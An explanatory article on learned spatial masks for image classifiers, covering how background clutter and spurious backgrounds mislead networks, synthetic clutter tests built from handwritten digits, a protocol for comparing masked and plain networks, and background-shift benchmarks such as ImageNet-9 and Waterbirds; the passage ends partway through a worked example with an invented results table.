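# Learned spatial masks for classifying cluttered images, and how their robustness is tested

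## What a spatial mask does, and why backgrounds mislead classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, such as bird species or diagnoses, and answers with the highest-scoring class. It learns from example images already labeled with their class. In most pictures, the object that determines the class fills only part of the frame. Its pixels are the foreground, and the rest are the background. A spatial mask assigns a weight to each image location to keep some regions and suppress others. Since about 2014, researchers have built classifiers that learn such masks, or learn to crop, partly to save computation and partly because a background that never reaches the classifier should not be able to mislead it.

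That last argument is sound within limits, which depend on how the background affected the score and how a network carries information from one part of an image to another.

### From pixels to a class score

Convolutional networks were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s and remain common. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example of a kernel with two weights, 1 and −1. On a white image with a black band down the middle, this kernel outputs 1 at the edge from white to black, −1 at the edge back to white, and 0 everywhere else. The grid of outputs is a feature map, which records where a certain pattern occurs. Real layers learn many kernels,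 and later layers run on the feature maps of earlier ones, so deeper layers detect more complex patterns.

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the region of the input image that can influence it. Two stacked layers with 2×2 kernels give each output a field of 3×3 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows that, for a plain chain of layers, the field's width is 1 plus a contribution from each layer. A layer's contribution is its kernel width minus 1, times the strides (step sizes) of all the layers before it. Because the strides multiply, fields grow fast. The paper gives widths of 212 pixels for the network VGG-16 (2014) and 483 for ResNet-50 (2015). The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so every value in ResNet-50's last feature map, even one located on the object, can depend on every pixel of the image. But according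 to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

Pooling merges neighbouring values of a feature map into one, by averaging them or keeping the largest. The last pooling step usually covers the whole map and leaves one number per feature, with no record of location. A final layer turns those numbers into class scores, which therefore combine evidence from the object and the background.

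*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer. The model cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a patch token, that also encodes the patch's position. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so the receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. The model accepts a token sequence of any length that fits in memory.

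### Selector and predictor

A classifier with a learned mask has two parts. The selector produces the mask or crop, and the predictor classifies what is left. They can be separate networks or two branches of the same network.

The simplest thing a selector can do is crop the image, which means cutting out a rectangle and rescaling it to the predictor's input size. Rescaling a region 56 pixels wide makes an object in it four times as wide. This helps with small objects, especially if the original photograph has more detail than the predictor's usual input. But a rectangle nearly always includes some background in its corners.

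Multiplying by a mask follows the object's outline more closely. Each pixel or feature x at location i becomes mᵢ·x, where mᵢ is the mask's weight there. A soft mask allows any weight between 0 and 1, and a hard mask allows only 0 or 1. A zeroed pixel remains in the input, typically as black or grey, and its border with the object is an edge that convolutional kernels respond to.

In a vision transformer, the selector can remove tokens from the sequence. If 20 of 196 patches lie on the object, the predictor can run on those 20, and the number of token pairs in self-attention falls from 38,416 to 400. Multiplying the other 176 tokens by zero would not reduce the number of pairs, because zeroed tokens stay in the sequence and still receive attention weight.

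Any of these operations can act on the input (early masking) or on the features the network computes from it (late masking). A late mask can let background information through, because the features it keeps may have receptive fields that include background.

### Clutter, competing objects and spurious backgrounds

People use "background noise" for at least three different problems, and a method that solves one of them may do nothing for another.

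Clutter is background content, such as foliage, texture or fragments of other objects, that carries no information about the class but can still affect the classifier's score. A distractor is a piece of clutter that resembles something the classifier responds to. Chikkerur, Serre and Poggio (2009), in *Attentive processing improves object recognition*, trained classifiers on isolated objects and then tested whether they could detect a given category in images with one, two, four or eight objects at random positions. With eight objects, detection fell to near chance. When a separate attention model isolated one region at a time for the classifier, accuracy hardly depended on the number of objects. They point out that max pooling gives some protection even without such a model, because it ignores distractors that produce a weaker response than the target. With more distractors, one is more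 likely to produce a stronger response. Some of the drop in detection probably came from training only on isolated objects.

A competing object is one that would be the right answer in another picture. Hu and Jacobs (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, started with a network that classified single handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 39.67% on images with two digits, only one of which was the target, and to 24.79% on images with three. A network that classified each digit with 92% accuracy and then picked one at random would score 46% with two digits and 31% with three. So most of the loss comes from having no way to tell which digit is the target, which better recognition would not fix. Hu and Jacobs then trained a second network, which received a cue such as "left" or "right" and multiplied the classifier's feature maps by weights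 between 0 and 1. Accuracy rose to 93.62% with two digits and 89.44% with three, without any change to the original classifier. The cue is necessary because a selector that found digits perfectly but had no rule for choosing among them would keep them all.

A spurious background correlates with the class in the training images but not in the test images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that identifies cows by detecting grass. This works if most cows in the training set stand on grass, but it fails for a cow on a beach. Test sets such as ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are designed to expose this reliance on backgrounds.

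A classifier can rely on which hospital an X-ray came from, just as it can rely on grass in the background of a photo. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, one where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia and one where 1.2% did. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but sorting those images by institution alone already gave 0.861. On images from a third institution, the network reached 0.815.

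They also compared training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both sites, the AUC was 0.739 on the ordinary test, which used images from the training sites, and 0.732 at the outside hospital. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, which made the site a stronger false cue for pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the ordinary test but fell to 0.641 at the outside hospital.

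Part of the cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, which a mask could remove. But Zech and colleagues found that, on average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in the final feature map each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This count probably exaggerates how widely the cue was spread, because each cell's receptive field reaches well beyond its own patch of the X-ray. Even so, they also suspect differences in image processing and compression, which would affect the lungs too, and a spatial mask can't remove a cue that lies on the object itself.

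A remedy for one problem therefore may not solve another. More training images from the same source teach a classifier to ignore clutter, because clutter doesn't help predict the label, but they also strengthen its reliance on a spurious background. Similarly, if a selector learns only from the predictor's success on the training set, nothing pushes its mask to drop the grass, because grass helps prediction there. A hand-drawn outline of the cow removes both the grass and the clutter, but if the picture contains two animals, someone still has to specify which one to outline.

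### A toy example with 196 patches

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the difference between random and systematic disturbance. An image has 196 patches, 20 of them on the object. Each object patch adds 1 unit of evidence for the true class. Each of the 176 background patches adds independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The classifier sums the contributions of all the patches and is right if the total is above zero.

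The object contributes 20. The noise terms are positive about as often as negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √176, or about 13.3. The signal-to-noise ratio is 20/√176, about 1.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the total drops below zero in roughly one image in fifteen.

If each background patch instead pushes 0.2 units towards a wrong class, the disturbance per patch is much smaller than before, a fifth of what one object patch contributes. But these pushes don't cancel. They add up to 176 × 0.2 = 35.2, which exceeds the object's total of 20, so the classifier gets every such image wrong. Any push above 20/176, or about 0.11 units per patch, would be enough.

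A perfect mask sets all 176 background contributions to zero, which removes both the noise and the push and leaves the object's 20 units of evidence. Other remedies can affect the two problems differently. If the same picture had four times as many patches, with the same share on the object, the signal-to-noise ratio would double to about 3, but the push would still outweigh the object by 1.76 to 1. Averaging instead of summing changes neither ratio. Keeping only the strongest response would make the random case worse, because the largest of 176 such noise values is typically about 2.7, well above the 1 that an object patch contributes.

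The example makes pooling look a little better than it is because it treats noise as independent from patch to patch. In real images, neighbouring patches of foliage look alike, so their noise is correlated. If blocks of four background patches shared the same noise value, the standard deviation of the sum would double and the ratio would fall to about 0.75. The example also leaves out competing objects. A second object of 20 patches would add 20 units for its own class and produce a tie, and a mask that kept both objects would preserve the tie.

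Making a model larger does not reliably stop backgrounds from misleading it either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. One test used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that place a car on an urban or rural background next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of car, background and second object a model handles worst. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. In comparisons that varied only model size, larger models lost 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on average, though gains were about as frequent as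 losses. The training data mattered more. Among models trained on sets of roughly two billion images, those trained on one curated set averaged 78.7% and those trained on an unfiltered set averaged 54.1%, although these averages mix different architectures.

### Where it matters in practice

Reliance on the background does most harm when a classifier learns from a few sources and is then used elsewhere, as in much of medical imaging. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, using whole images for some and images with either the lungs or everything else blacked out for others. For all five conditions they studied, the networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. A radiology resident who examined images without the lung region found 2 of the 35 conditions present,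 one of which was an enlarged heart, still visible without the lungs. False cues may not explain the whole gap, because a tight lung outline also removes nearby tissue with diagnostic value, and scores recovered considerably when a looser rectangle replaced the outline. On X-rays from an American hospital, the networks trained without lungs scored AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. Those trained on the outlined lungs alone did hardly better, at 0.53 to 0.60, but this test used unmasked images, unlike anything in their training. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) advises against masking everything outside the lungs by default. In that study, masking helped to identify normal X-rays without necessarily helping to tell one abnormality from another.

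## Building a test with synthetic clutter

When a mask changes a classifier's accuracy on real images such as chest X-rays, the change can have several causes. Artificial images make these causes easier to separate. A program that places a handwritten digit on a canvas and adds distractors can vary one property of the clutter while keeping the others fixed. It can also store the exact positions of the digit's pixels, so nobody has to outline the digit by hand.

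Each setting of a program that generates clutter tests something different. Adding distractors raises the chance that one lands close to the object or triggers a stronger response than the object does. Size and contrast determine whether a selector can succeed with a crude rule, such as picking the largest or brightest thing. Distractors near the object share receptive fields and pooling regions with it, while distant ones mainly test whether the selector can search. Distractors that look more like the object require the network to make finer distinctions. If the same kind of clutter also appeared in training, a good score may only mean that the network learned to ignore that kind.

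### Digit fragments on a blank canvas

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) described a method for building cluttered test images that later work on glimpses adapted. (A glimpse is a small patch of the image, read at a location the network has chosen.) The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. In Translated MNIST, each digit is placed at random on a larger blank canvas. Cluttered Translated MNIST adds 8×8-pixel patches cut from other digits, also placed at random: 4 patches on a 60×60 canvas, or 8 on a 100×100 canvas. The classifier has to name the one complete digit. A digit has 33×33 = 1,089 possible positions on the smaller canvas, so 50,000 training digits yield about 54 million different images before clutter is added.

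The version without clutter serves as the control. On 60×60 canvases, a small convolutional network misclassified 2.31% of images without clutter and 7.83% with four fragments. On 100×100 canvases with eight fragments, it misclassified 16.51%. The extra fragments may not be the only cause of this second increase, because the canvas also grew and the network's hidden layer shrank from 256 units to 86. The fragments cover a smaller share of the larger canvas, at most 5.1% compared with 7.1% of the smaller one.

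The recipe also allows fragments to land on the digit. If each fragment lies wholly inside the canvas and all positions are equally likely, about 40% of fragments overlap the digit's 28×28 frame on the small canvas, and about 14% on the large one. This averages 1.6 overlapping fragments per image on the small canvas and 1.1 on the large one. The digit is therefore harder to find on the large canvas, but there is less clutter that cropping around the digit can't remove.

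With a fixed number of small fragments, a selector could also find the digit without learning the shapes of digits. A complete digit usually has more lit pixels than any single fragment, so the selector could simply count the lit pixels in each region. Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (*Emergence of Foveal Image Sampling from Learning to Attend in Visual Scenes*, 2016) therefore drew the number of fragments at random, from 0 to 20 per 100×100 image. With many fragments, a crowded spot can contain as many lit pixels as a digit.

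This was a precaution, not a response to a model that had exploited the loophole. It probably closes the loophole only in part, since counting lit pixels should still work on images that happen to get few fragments. A few lines of code can check this by picking the window with the most lit pixels in each image and recording how often it contains the digit. If it nearly always does, a learned selector's success on the test is weak evidence that it learned to recognise anything.

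Cheung and colleagues also made a second dataset in which they resized each digit by a random factor between 0.33 and 3. The smallest digits are then about 9 pixels wide, barely larger than an 8×8 fragment, so size no longer reliably distinguishes the digit from the clutter. The errors of their three glimpse models rose by about 20 percentage points. Some of that rise must come from digits that are too small to read, so we can't tell from it how much the models had relied on size.

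### Crowding experiments

Psychologists have for decades studied a related problem in people, called crowding. A person who easily recognises an object on its own fails to recognise it when other objects, called flankers, are close to it, even though nothing covers it. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) tested whether neural networks have the same problem.

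The targets were the even MNIST digits, so a random guess is right one time in five. The flankers were odd MNIST digits, printed letters in many typefaces (from notMNIST) or handwritten characters (from Omniglot). The images were 1,920 pixels wide, and the targets and flankers were 120 pixels wide. The target appeared alone, with one flanker on the side towards the image centre, with one on the side towards the edge, or with identical flankers on both sides. One series of tests increased the target's eccentricity (its distance from the image centre) while keeping the spacing at 120 pixels. Another kept the target in place and moved the flankers away from it.

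They compared an ordinary network with three convolutional layers to an "eccentricity-dependent" network modelled on the retina. The ordinary network received the whole image shrunk to 60×60 pixels. The eccentricity-dependent network received 11 square crops around the image centre, from 60 to 1,920 pixels wide, each resized to 60×60, so it got the centre in fine detail and the surroundings only coarsely.

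In networks trained on isolated digits, two flankers impaired recognition at least as much as one, and close flankers impaired it more than distant ones. Volokitin and colleagues attribute the effect of spacing to pooling, which merges neighbouring responses. Eccentricity made no difference to the ordinary network, as expected, because it applies the same kernels across the whole image.

The effect of similarity is less clear. Odd digits interfered slightly more than Omniglot characters, which fits the idea that flankers interfere more when they resemble the target. But notMNIST letters, the least digit-like of the three, interfered the most. This is probably because about 40% of their pixels are white, compared with about 20% for the other two sets, and because they have more edges for the kernels to respond to. A test of similarity should therefore use flankers with the same proportion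 of white pixels.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, objected that these networks were too small, and that repeatedly sampling the centre may have biased them toward whatever object was there. They trained three larger networks on single letters at a fixed place in a 224×224 image, and on photographs of ruins and neighbourhoods. Flanking letters, 25 to 45 pixels from the target, appeared only in the test.

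The accuracy of a network with five convolutional layers fell from 96.97% to 35% or lower when a single flanker appeared, and moving the flanker farther away hardly helped. DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network whose layers also feed directly into many later ones, did far better, reaching 96.11% without a flanker, 95.31% with one above the target's level and 89.47% with one below it. The comparison isn't exact, because only the DenseNet images became blurrier away from the centre. Still, it suggests a better architecture can remove much of the damage without any mask, so a mask tested only against a weak network may look more useful than it is.

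When VGG-16 and DenseNet named the wrong letter, they named the flanker hardly more often than any other letter. The flanker made the target harder to identify but didn't compete with it as a possible answer, unlike the second digit in Hu and Jacobs's experiments. Lonnqvist and colleagues think the networks had become sensitive to the target's position, which never changed in training. A test of competition should therefore vary the target's position.

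The crowding study found no consistent effect of similarity. Black flankers impaired recognition of black letters no more than white flankers did. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) did find an effect when it tested whether three such models could detect a given item among distractors. Accuracy fell steadily as the most similar distractor became more similar to the target, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present. These correlations are based on averages over groups of trials, so similarity predicts individual answers less well than they suggest. The two studies' results may differ because they assessed similarity differently. The 2026 study computed it from the models' internal representations, while the crowding study varied the colour and size of letters, which may have little effect on a network trained to tell letter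 shapes apart.

The number of distractors matters less when the target is easy to tell apart from them. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) compared two search tasks. When a single feature distinguished the target, every model in the study's main results found it without error, regardless of the number of distractors. When the target shared features with the distractors, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning does not remove the problem. More distractors, or more confusing ones, lowered accuracy without making the models reason for much longer.

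People sometimes find a target easier to identify when extra flankers surround it, an effect called uncrowding. A test with only two levels of clutter would miss accuracy that falls and then rises as flankers are added. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for neural networks, includes a generator for images that test for uncrowding. It places a pair of offset line segments inside or beside one to three rows of shapes, with up to seven shapes in each row.

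### Clutter that was absent from training

Volokitin and colleagues tried to reduce crowding by adding clutter to the training images. They flanked the target with two identical odd digits, always 120 pixels away. When tested at that spacing, both of their network designs recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones, but at 240 pixels they recognised flanked digits less accurately than isolated ones. The researchers conclude that a network would have to train on every possible arrangement of clutter to be robust to all of it, which is infeasible.

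The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The clutter was always two identical flankers at one spacing, so a network could learn that particular arrangement, and the better score on flanked digits than on isolated ones suggests that it did. Training on clutter that varies in number, spacing and type may well generalize further. The later studies of vision-language models don't settle this, because their results concern the number and similarity of distractors at test time, not whether training on one kind of clutter protects against another.

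Volokitin and colleagues also pasted digits into photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, and tested networks trained only on isolated digits. Only the eccentricity-dependent network without a step that evened out the contrast of its crops could still recognise the digits, and only when they were near the image centre. In effect, its crops had already been aimed at the digit, and the researchers suggest pairing the network with a mechanism for choosing where to look.

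But resolution may explain part of its advantage. The ordinary network received the whole 1,920-pixel image shrunk to 60 pixels, which left a 120-pixel digit less than 4 pixels wide. In a crop 170 pixels wide, the same digit is about 42 pixels wide after resizing. A fair comparison would give both networks the same detail, so that only the treatment of clutter differs.

Shen and Amit (2017), in *Deformable Classifiers*, trained a classifier on 1,000 clean digits and tested it on digits with two kinds of clutter added. For each of the ten classes, the classifier warps the image to look as much like that class as possible, and it then picks the class with the highest score. It misclassified 2% of clean test digits. The error rate rose to 10.18% when parts of two other digits flanked the target and to 11.41% when random patches of digit strokes surrounded it, although none of the clutter touched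 the target.

They then gave each class a mask that removed everything outside the average shape of its digits before scoring. Accuracy rose to 91.07% with flanking digits but fell to 86.91% with random patches. Testing only one type of clutter would have led to the wrong general conclusion about the mask.

One cause of failure was that a mask can make one digit look like another. If the mask for 7 removes part of a 9, what remains can look like a clean 7, and the classifier receives no information about what was removed. Shen and Amit therefore trained a second network, again on images without clutter, to compare all ten masked versions of an image. It reached 93.47% accuracy with flanking digits and 91.86% with random patches.

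### Digits on photographs

Random fragments carry no information about the class, so none of these tests measures the effect of a spurious background. *Masking your problems away* (Nouwens, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests this with MNIST digits placed on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour images of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and deer. The label is always the digit.

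The program first adds a blank border to bring the digit to 32×32 pixels and scales all values to lie between 0 and 1. It then computes each pixel as

pixel = (1 − M)·C + M·T,

where M is the brightness of the digit image at that place, C is the photograph's value and T is the chosen digit colour. Where M is 0, the photograph remains unchanged. In the middle of a stroke, where M is 1, only the digit colour remains. At a soft edge with M = 0.75, a background value of 0.4 and a black digit (T = 0), the result is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

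Each digit class has its own n background photographs, and no two classes share one. With n = 1, every 3 in the training set appears on the same photograph, so a network can ignore the digit and still classify every training image correctly. Increasing n makes this shortcut harder to learn but no less reliable. At n = 64, the background still identifies the class perfectly, but the network would have to memorise 640 photographs to use it, so learning ten digit shapes becomes easier.

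Nouwens tested each network twice with new digits, once on the training photographs and once on photographs not used in training. The second is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its images differ systematically from the training images. The plain network was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s with about 62,000 parameters. Averaged over ten generated datasets, its accuracy on the training photographs was close to 100% for every n. On new photographs it was about 15% at n = 1, where guessing would give 10%, and the gap between the two accuracies had almost disappeared at n = 64.

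Training on varied backgrounds did protect this network against backgrounds it had never seen, so the crowding study's pessimistic conclusion doesn't always hold. But the new photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the result doesn't show that the network would be robust to other kinds of clutter, such as digit fragments or printed letters.

Contrast affects the difficulty here too. At n = 32, the plain network reached only about 80% on new photographs with black or white digits, but nearly closed the gap with magenta digits, a colour rarer in CIFAR-10. Whether adding a mask layer helped also depended on the digit's colour, so a result for one colour should not be taken to represent the whole dataset.

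Testing on new photographs breaks the link between background and class, but it also introduces unfamiliar pictures. Hidayat (2026) separates these two effects in another Delft bachelor thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using a second test that keeps the training photographs but reassigns them to different digits. At n = 4, a LeNet-style network scored 45.7% on new photographs and 37.5% on reassigned ones. A familiar background associated with the wrong digit apparently lowers accuracy more than an unfamiliar background does.

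The reassigned photographs also give a direct measure of the shortcut. The background-follow rate is the share of images for which the network predicts the digit that the photograph was paired with in training. At n = 8, the network had an accuracy of 71.3% and a follow rate of 26.9%. An ensemble, which averages eight such networks, had an accuracy of 88.4% and a follow rate of 16.3%. The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, so some photographs must still have been paired with their training digit after the reassignment. Because of these matches, even a classifier that ignored backgrounds would have a follow rate above zero, and a new version of the test should rule them out.

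Hidayat also ran the network on digits without a background, and it reached about 94% even at n = 1. This confirms that the digits alone contain enough information and that the photographs cause the low scores.

Choices unrelated to masks can change these results by tens of percentage points. At n = 8, training with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, raised accuracy on reassigned photographs by 33.1 points. Two larger networks, with about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters, scored 13.0% and 26.6%, while the LeNet-style one scored 71.3%. Their extra capacity may make it easier to memorise backgrounds, but their architectures also differ, so there may be other explanations. Results also vary between repeated runs. *Generalization and Data Transformation Invariance of Visual Attention Models* (De Kruijff, 2022), an earlier Delft bachelor thesis with the same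 kind of dataset, compared self-attention layers with convolutions over ten repetitions. At high n, the attention networks' results varied too much between runs to establish which design was better.

### A protocol for comparing a mask with a plain network

The following procedure suits a comparison between a classifier with a learned mask or crop and one without. The specific numbers are suggestions.

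1. Write the clutter generator first and fix its settings and random seeds before training any network. Both classifiers should train on the same images and take the same test. Keep the true digit pixels for every image, and run the pixel-counting rule to look for loopholes.

2. Hold out at least one whole type of clutter. For instance, train on digit fragments and test on fragments, printed letters and photographs. Choose learning rates and stopping times on validation images with the training clutter only, because tuning on the held-out type turns it into a familiar one. Equalise the amount of ink where the comparison is about shape.

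3. Plot accuracy against the clutter level, with a separate curve for each clutter type. If training used 0 to 8 pieces, test at 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An advantage that is already there at 0 pieces comes from something other than resistance to clutter, such as extra capacity or a zoomed view of the digit. For spurious backgrounds, plot accuracy against n, and test on both new and reassigned photographs.

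4. Add a run with an oracle mask, which is a mask made with information unavailable in use, here the true digit pixels. Train a predictor on digits cut out this way and test it on the same kind of image. Its accuracy shows roughly how much a perfect selector could gain. If it barely beats the plain network, the test has no room to show a benefit.

5. Match the parameters by widening the plain network until it is as large as the selector and predictor together. In Hidayat's experiments at n = 16, a single network with 369,000 parameters beat a pair of smaller ones with 349,000 in total by 25.4 points, so a comparison with one of the small networks alone would have given the pair too much credit. Report computation and input resolution as well, since a crop can give the predictor more detail at the same parameter count.

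6. Repeat everything with several generated datasets and several training runs on each. Hidayat used five datasets with four runs each for the small network, and computed confidence intervals that resample both levels. A larger test set is no substitute. With 10,000 test images and 90% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of images is only 0.3 points, while the difference between two training runs can be many times that. Report failed runs too: at n = 64, Hidayat excluded half of the results for one larger network because accuracy was below 90% even on the ordinary test, and an average over the rest describes only the cases where training worked.

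## Testing on photographs with changed backgrounds

Real objects vary in outline, texture and surroundings at once, so a result on digits may not carry over to them. Several public tests therefore use photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects, and vary the background. Some paste a cut-out object onto a new background, which gives full control over which object appears on which background but leaves traces of the editing. Others collect unedited photographs of objects in usual and unusual places. These have no editing traces, but the two sets may differ in more than their backgrounds.

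### ImageNet-9 and "Noise or Signal"

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 to measure how much ordinary classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. Every image has exactly one bounding box, a rectangle around the object.

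To make background-only images, they removed everything inside the box and filled the hole with black or with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided neural networks that generate a plausible filling, because such a network might redraw the removed object, such as an insect on a flower. To cut out the objects, they used GrabCut, an older algorithm that separates foreground from background without a hand-drawn outline, and they manually removed bad cut-outs from the test set.

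They then pasted the cut-outs onto the filled-in backgrounds of other images. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from an image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class, and in Mixed-Next it comes from the next class on the list, so each class is always paired with backgrounds from the same wrong class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Comparing these two sets, rather than Mixed-Rand and the original photographs, largely cancels the effect of the editing, because both sets have rough edges and remnants of the old background.

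Networks trained only on background images classified 40–50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from the size of the filled box, because a network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.

The background gap was 6.0 to 13.6 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 12.6 to 22.0 points for five trained on only the nine classes. ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points when trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly reduced it.

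They also tested the worst case by searching for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, at least one of the many candidate backgrounds made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background fooled a ResNet-50 on 52% of the non-insect objects, and at least one insect background fooled it on 66.55% of them.

The study also reports that 35% of images *require* their background, which is probably too high. This figure is the share of images that a network classified correctly in the original but got wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, but it also fell to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so pasting and the loss of the original scene account for about 12 of the 32 points. A random background can also mislead the network, so an error on one doesn't prove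 that the object alone wasn't enough to classify the image.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to get more information from backgrounds and be misled by them less. The least accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks, at 67.9%, classified 15.7% of background-only images correctly and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate, at 80.0%, classified 20.6% correctly and had a gap of 7.8 points. The gap did not shrink steadily as accuracy rose, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap but two other networks were more accurate.

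Training on Mixed-Rand images removed the gap, with the network scoring 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. But it scored only 73.2% on the original photographs, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on them. A mask that removes backgrounds may similarly lower accuracy on unedited images, so reports on such masks should give that accuracy as well as the gap.

### Other ways to change the background

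Waterbirds also uses pasted objects, but it builds the false cue into the training set. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and the scenes come from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl form one class, and all other birds form the second. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background, while in the test set half of each class appears on water and half on land.

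Class and background together define four groups. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives their shares of the training set as 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. The 100% version leaves out the last two groups. This changes the problem, because many remedies give more weight to those exceptions and this version has none.

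TravelingBirds treats the 200 species as separate classes. In training, each species appears against its own type of background, and the test reassigns these types among the species, much as Hidayat did with digits. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a second object are false cues, so the test can show whether a method reduces reliance on one but not the other.

MetaShift sorts ordinary photographs by their context. In its most common version, the task is to classify cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor surroundings as the false cue. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, which also uses unedited photographs. It is designed to test CLIP, a widely used family of vision-language models trained on captioned images. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests were based on the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models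 and may therefore miss those of CLIP. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal covers 45 animals whose labels match ImageNet classes. A "common" set shows them in typical habitats and a "counter" set shows them in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass.

Hard ImageNet collects ImageNet classes that can be guessed from the surroundings, and it supplies outlines so that a tester can delete the object. ImageNet-D uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce objects in unusual scenes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), which tested its segmentation method OCCAM on ImageNet-D and four other sets in the table, describes ImageNet-D's images as more realistic than cut-and-paste ones. But ImageNet-D includes only images that several existing models got wrong, so a low score partly reflects how the images were chosen.

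| Test | Classes | What changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 | Pasted background from the same or a random class | Background gap |
| Waterbirds | 2 | Pasted land or water scene, matching the class in 95% or 100% of training images | Worst-group accuracy |
| TravelingBirds | 200 | Pasted scene type, reassigned among species in the test | Accuracy after reassignment |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 2 | Indoor or outdoor surroundings, unedited | Worst-group accuracy |
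| UrbanCars | 2 | Pasted scene and second object | Worst-group accuracy |
| Hard ImageNet | 15 | Unedited photographs with strong background cues | Loss of accuracy when the object is deleted |
| CounterAnimal | 45 | Usual or unusual habitat, unedited | Accuracy on common minus counter |
| ImageNet-D, background subset | 113 in the whole set | Generated scenes | Accuracy |

### Four measures on one invented table

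Let a₉ be the accuracy in group g and w₉ the weight of that group, with the weights adding up to 1. Let Aᵢ be the weight that an attribution map gives to pixel i. (An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. The formula below assumes weights of zero or more.) The four measures are then

average accuracy = Σ w₉·a₉

worst-group accuracy = the smallest a₉

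background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

energy pointing game score = Σ Aᵢ over the object's pixels ÷ Σ Aᵢ over all pixels

The following results for a bird classifier are invented. The last column shows how 10 units of attribution are split between the bird and the background. For simplicity, the split is the same for every image in a group.

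| Group (invented data) | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Attribution, bird : background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% | 6 : 4 |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 40 | 80% | 5 : 5 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 25 | 50% | 3 : 7 |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 190 | 95% | 5 : 5 |

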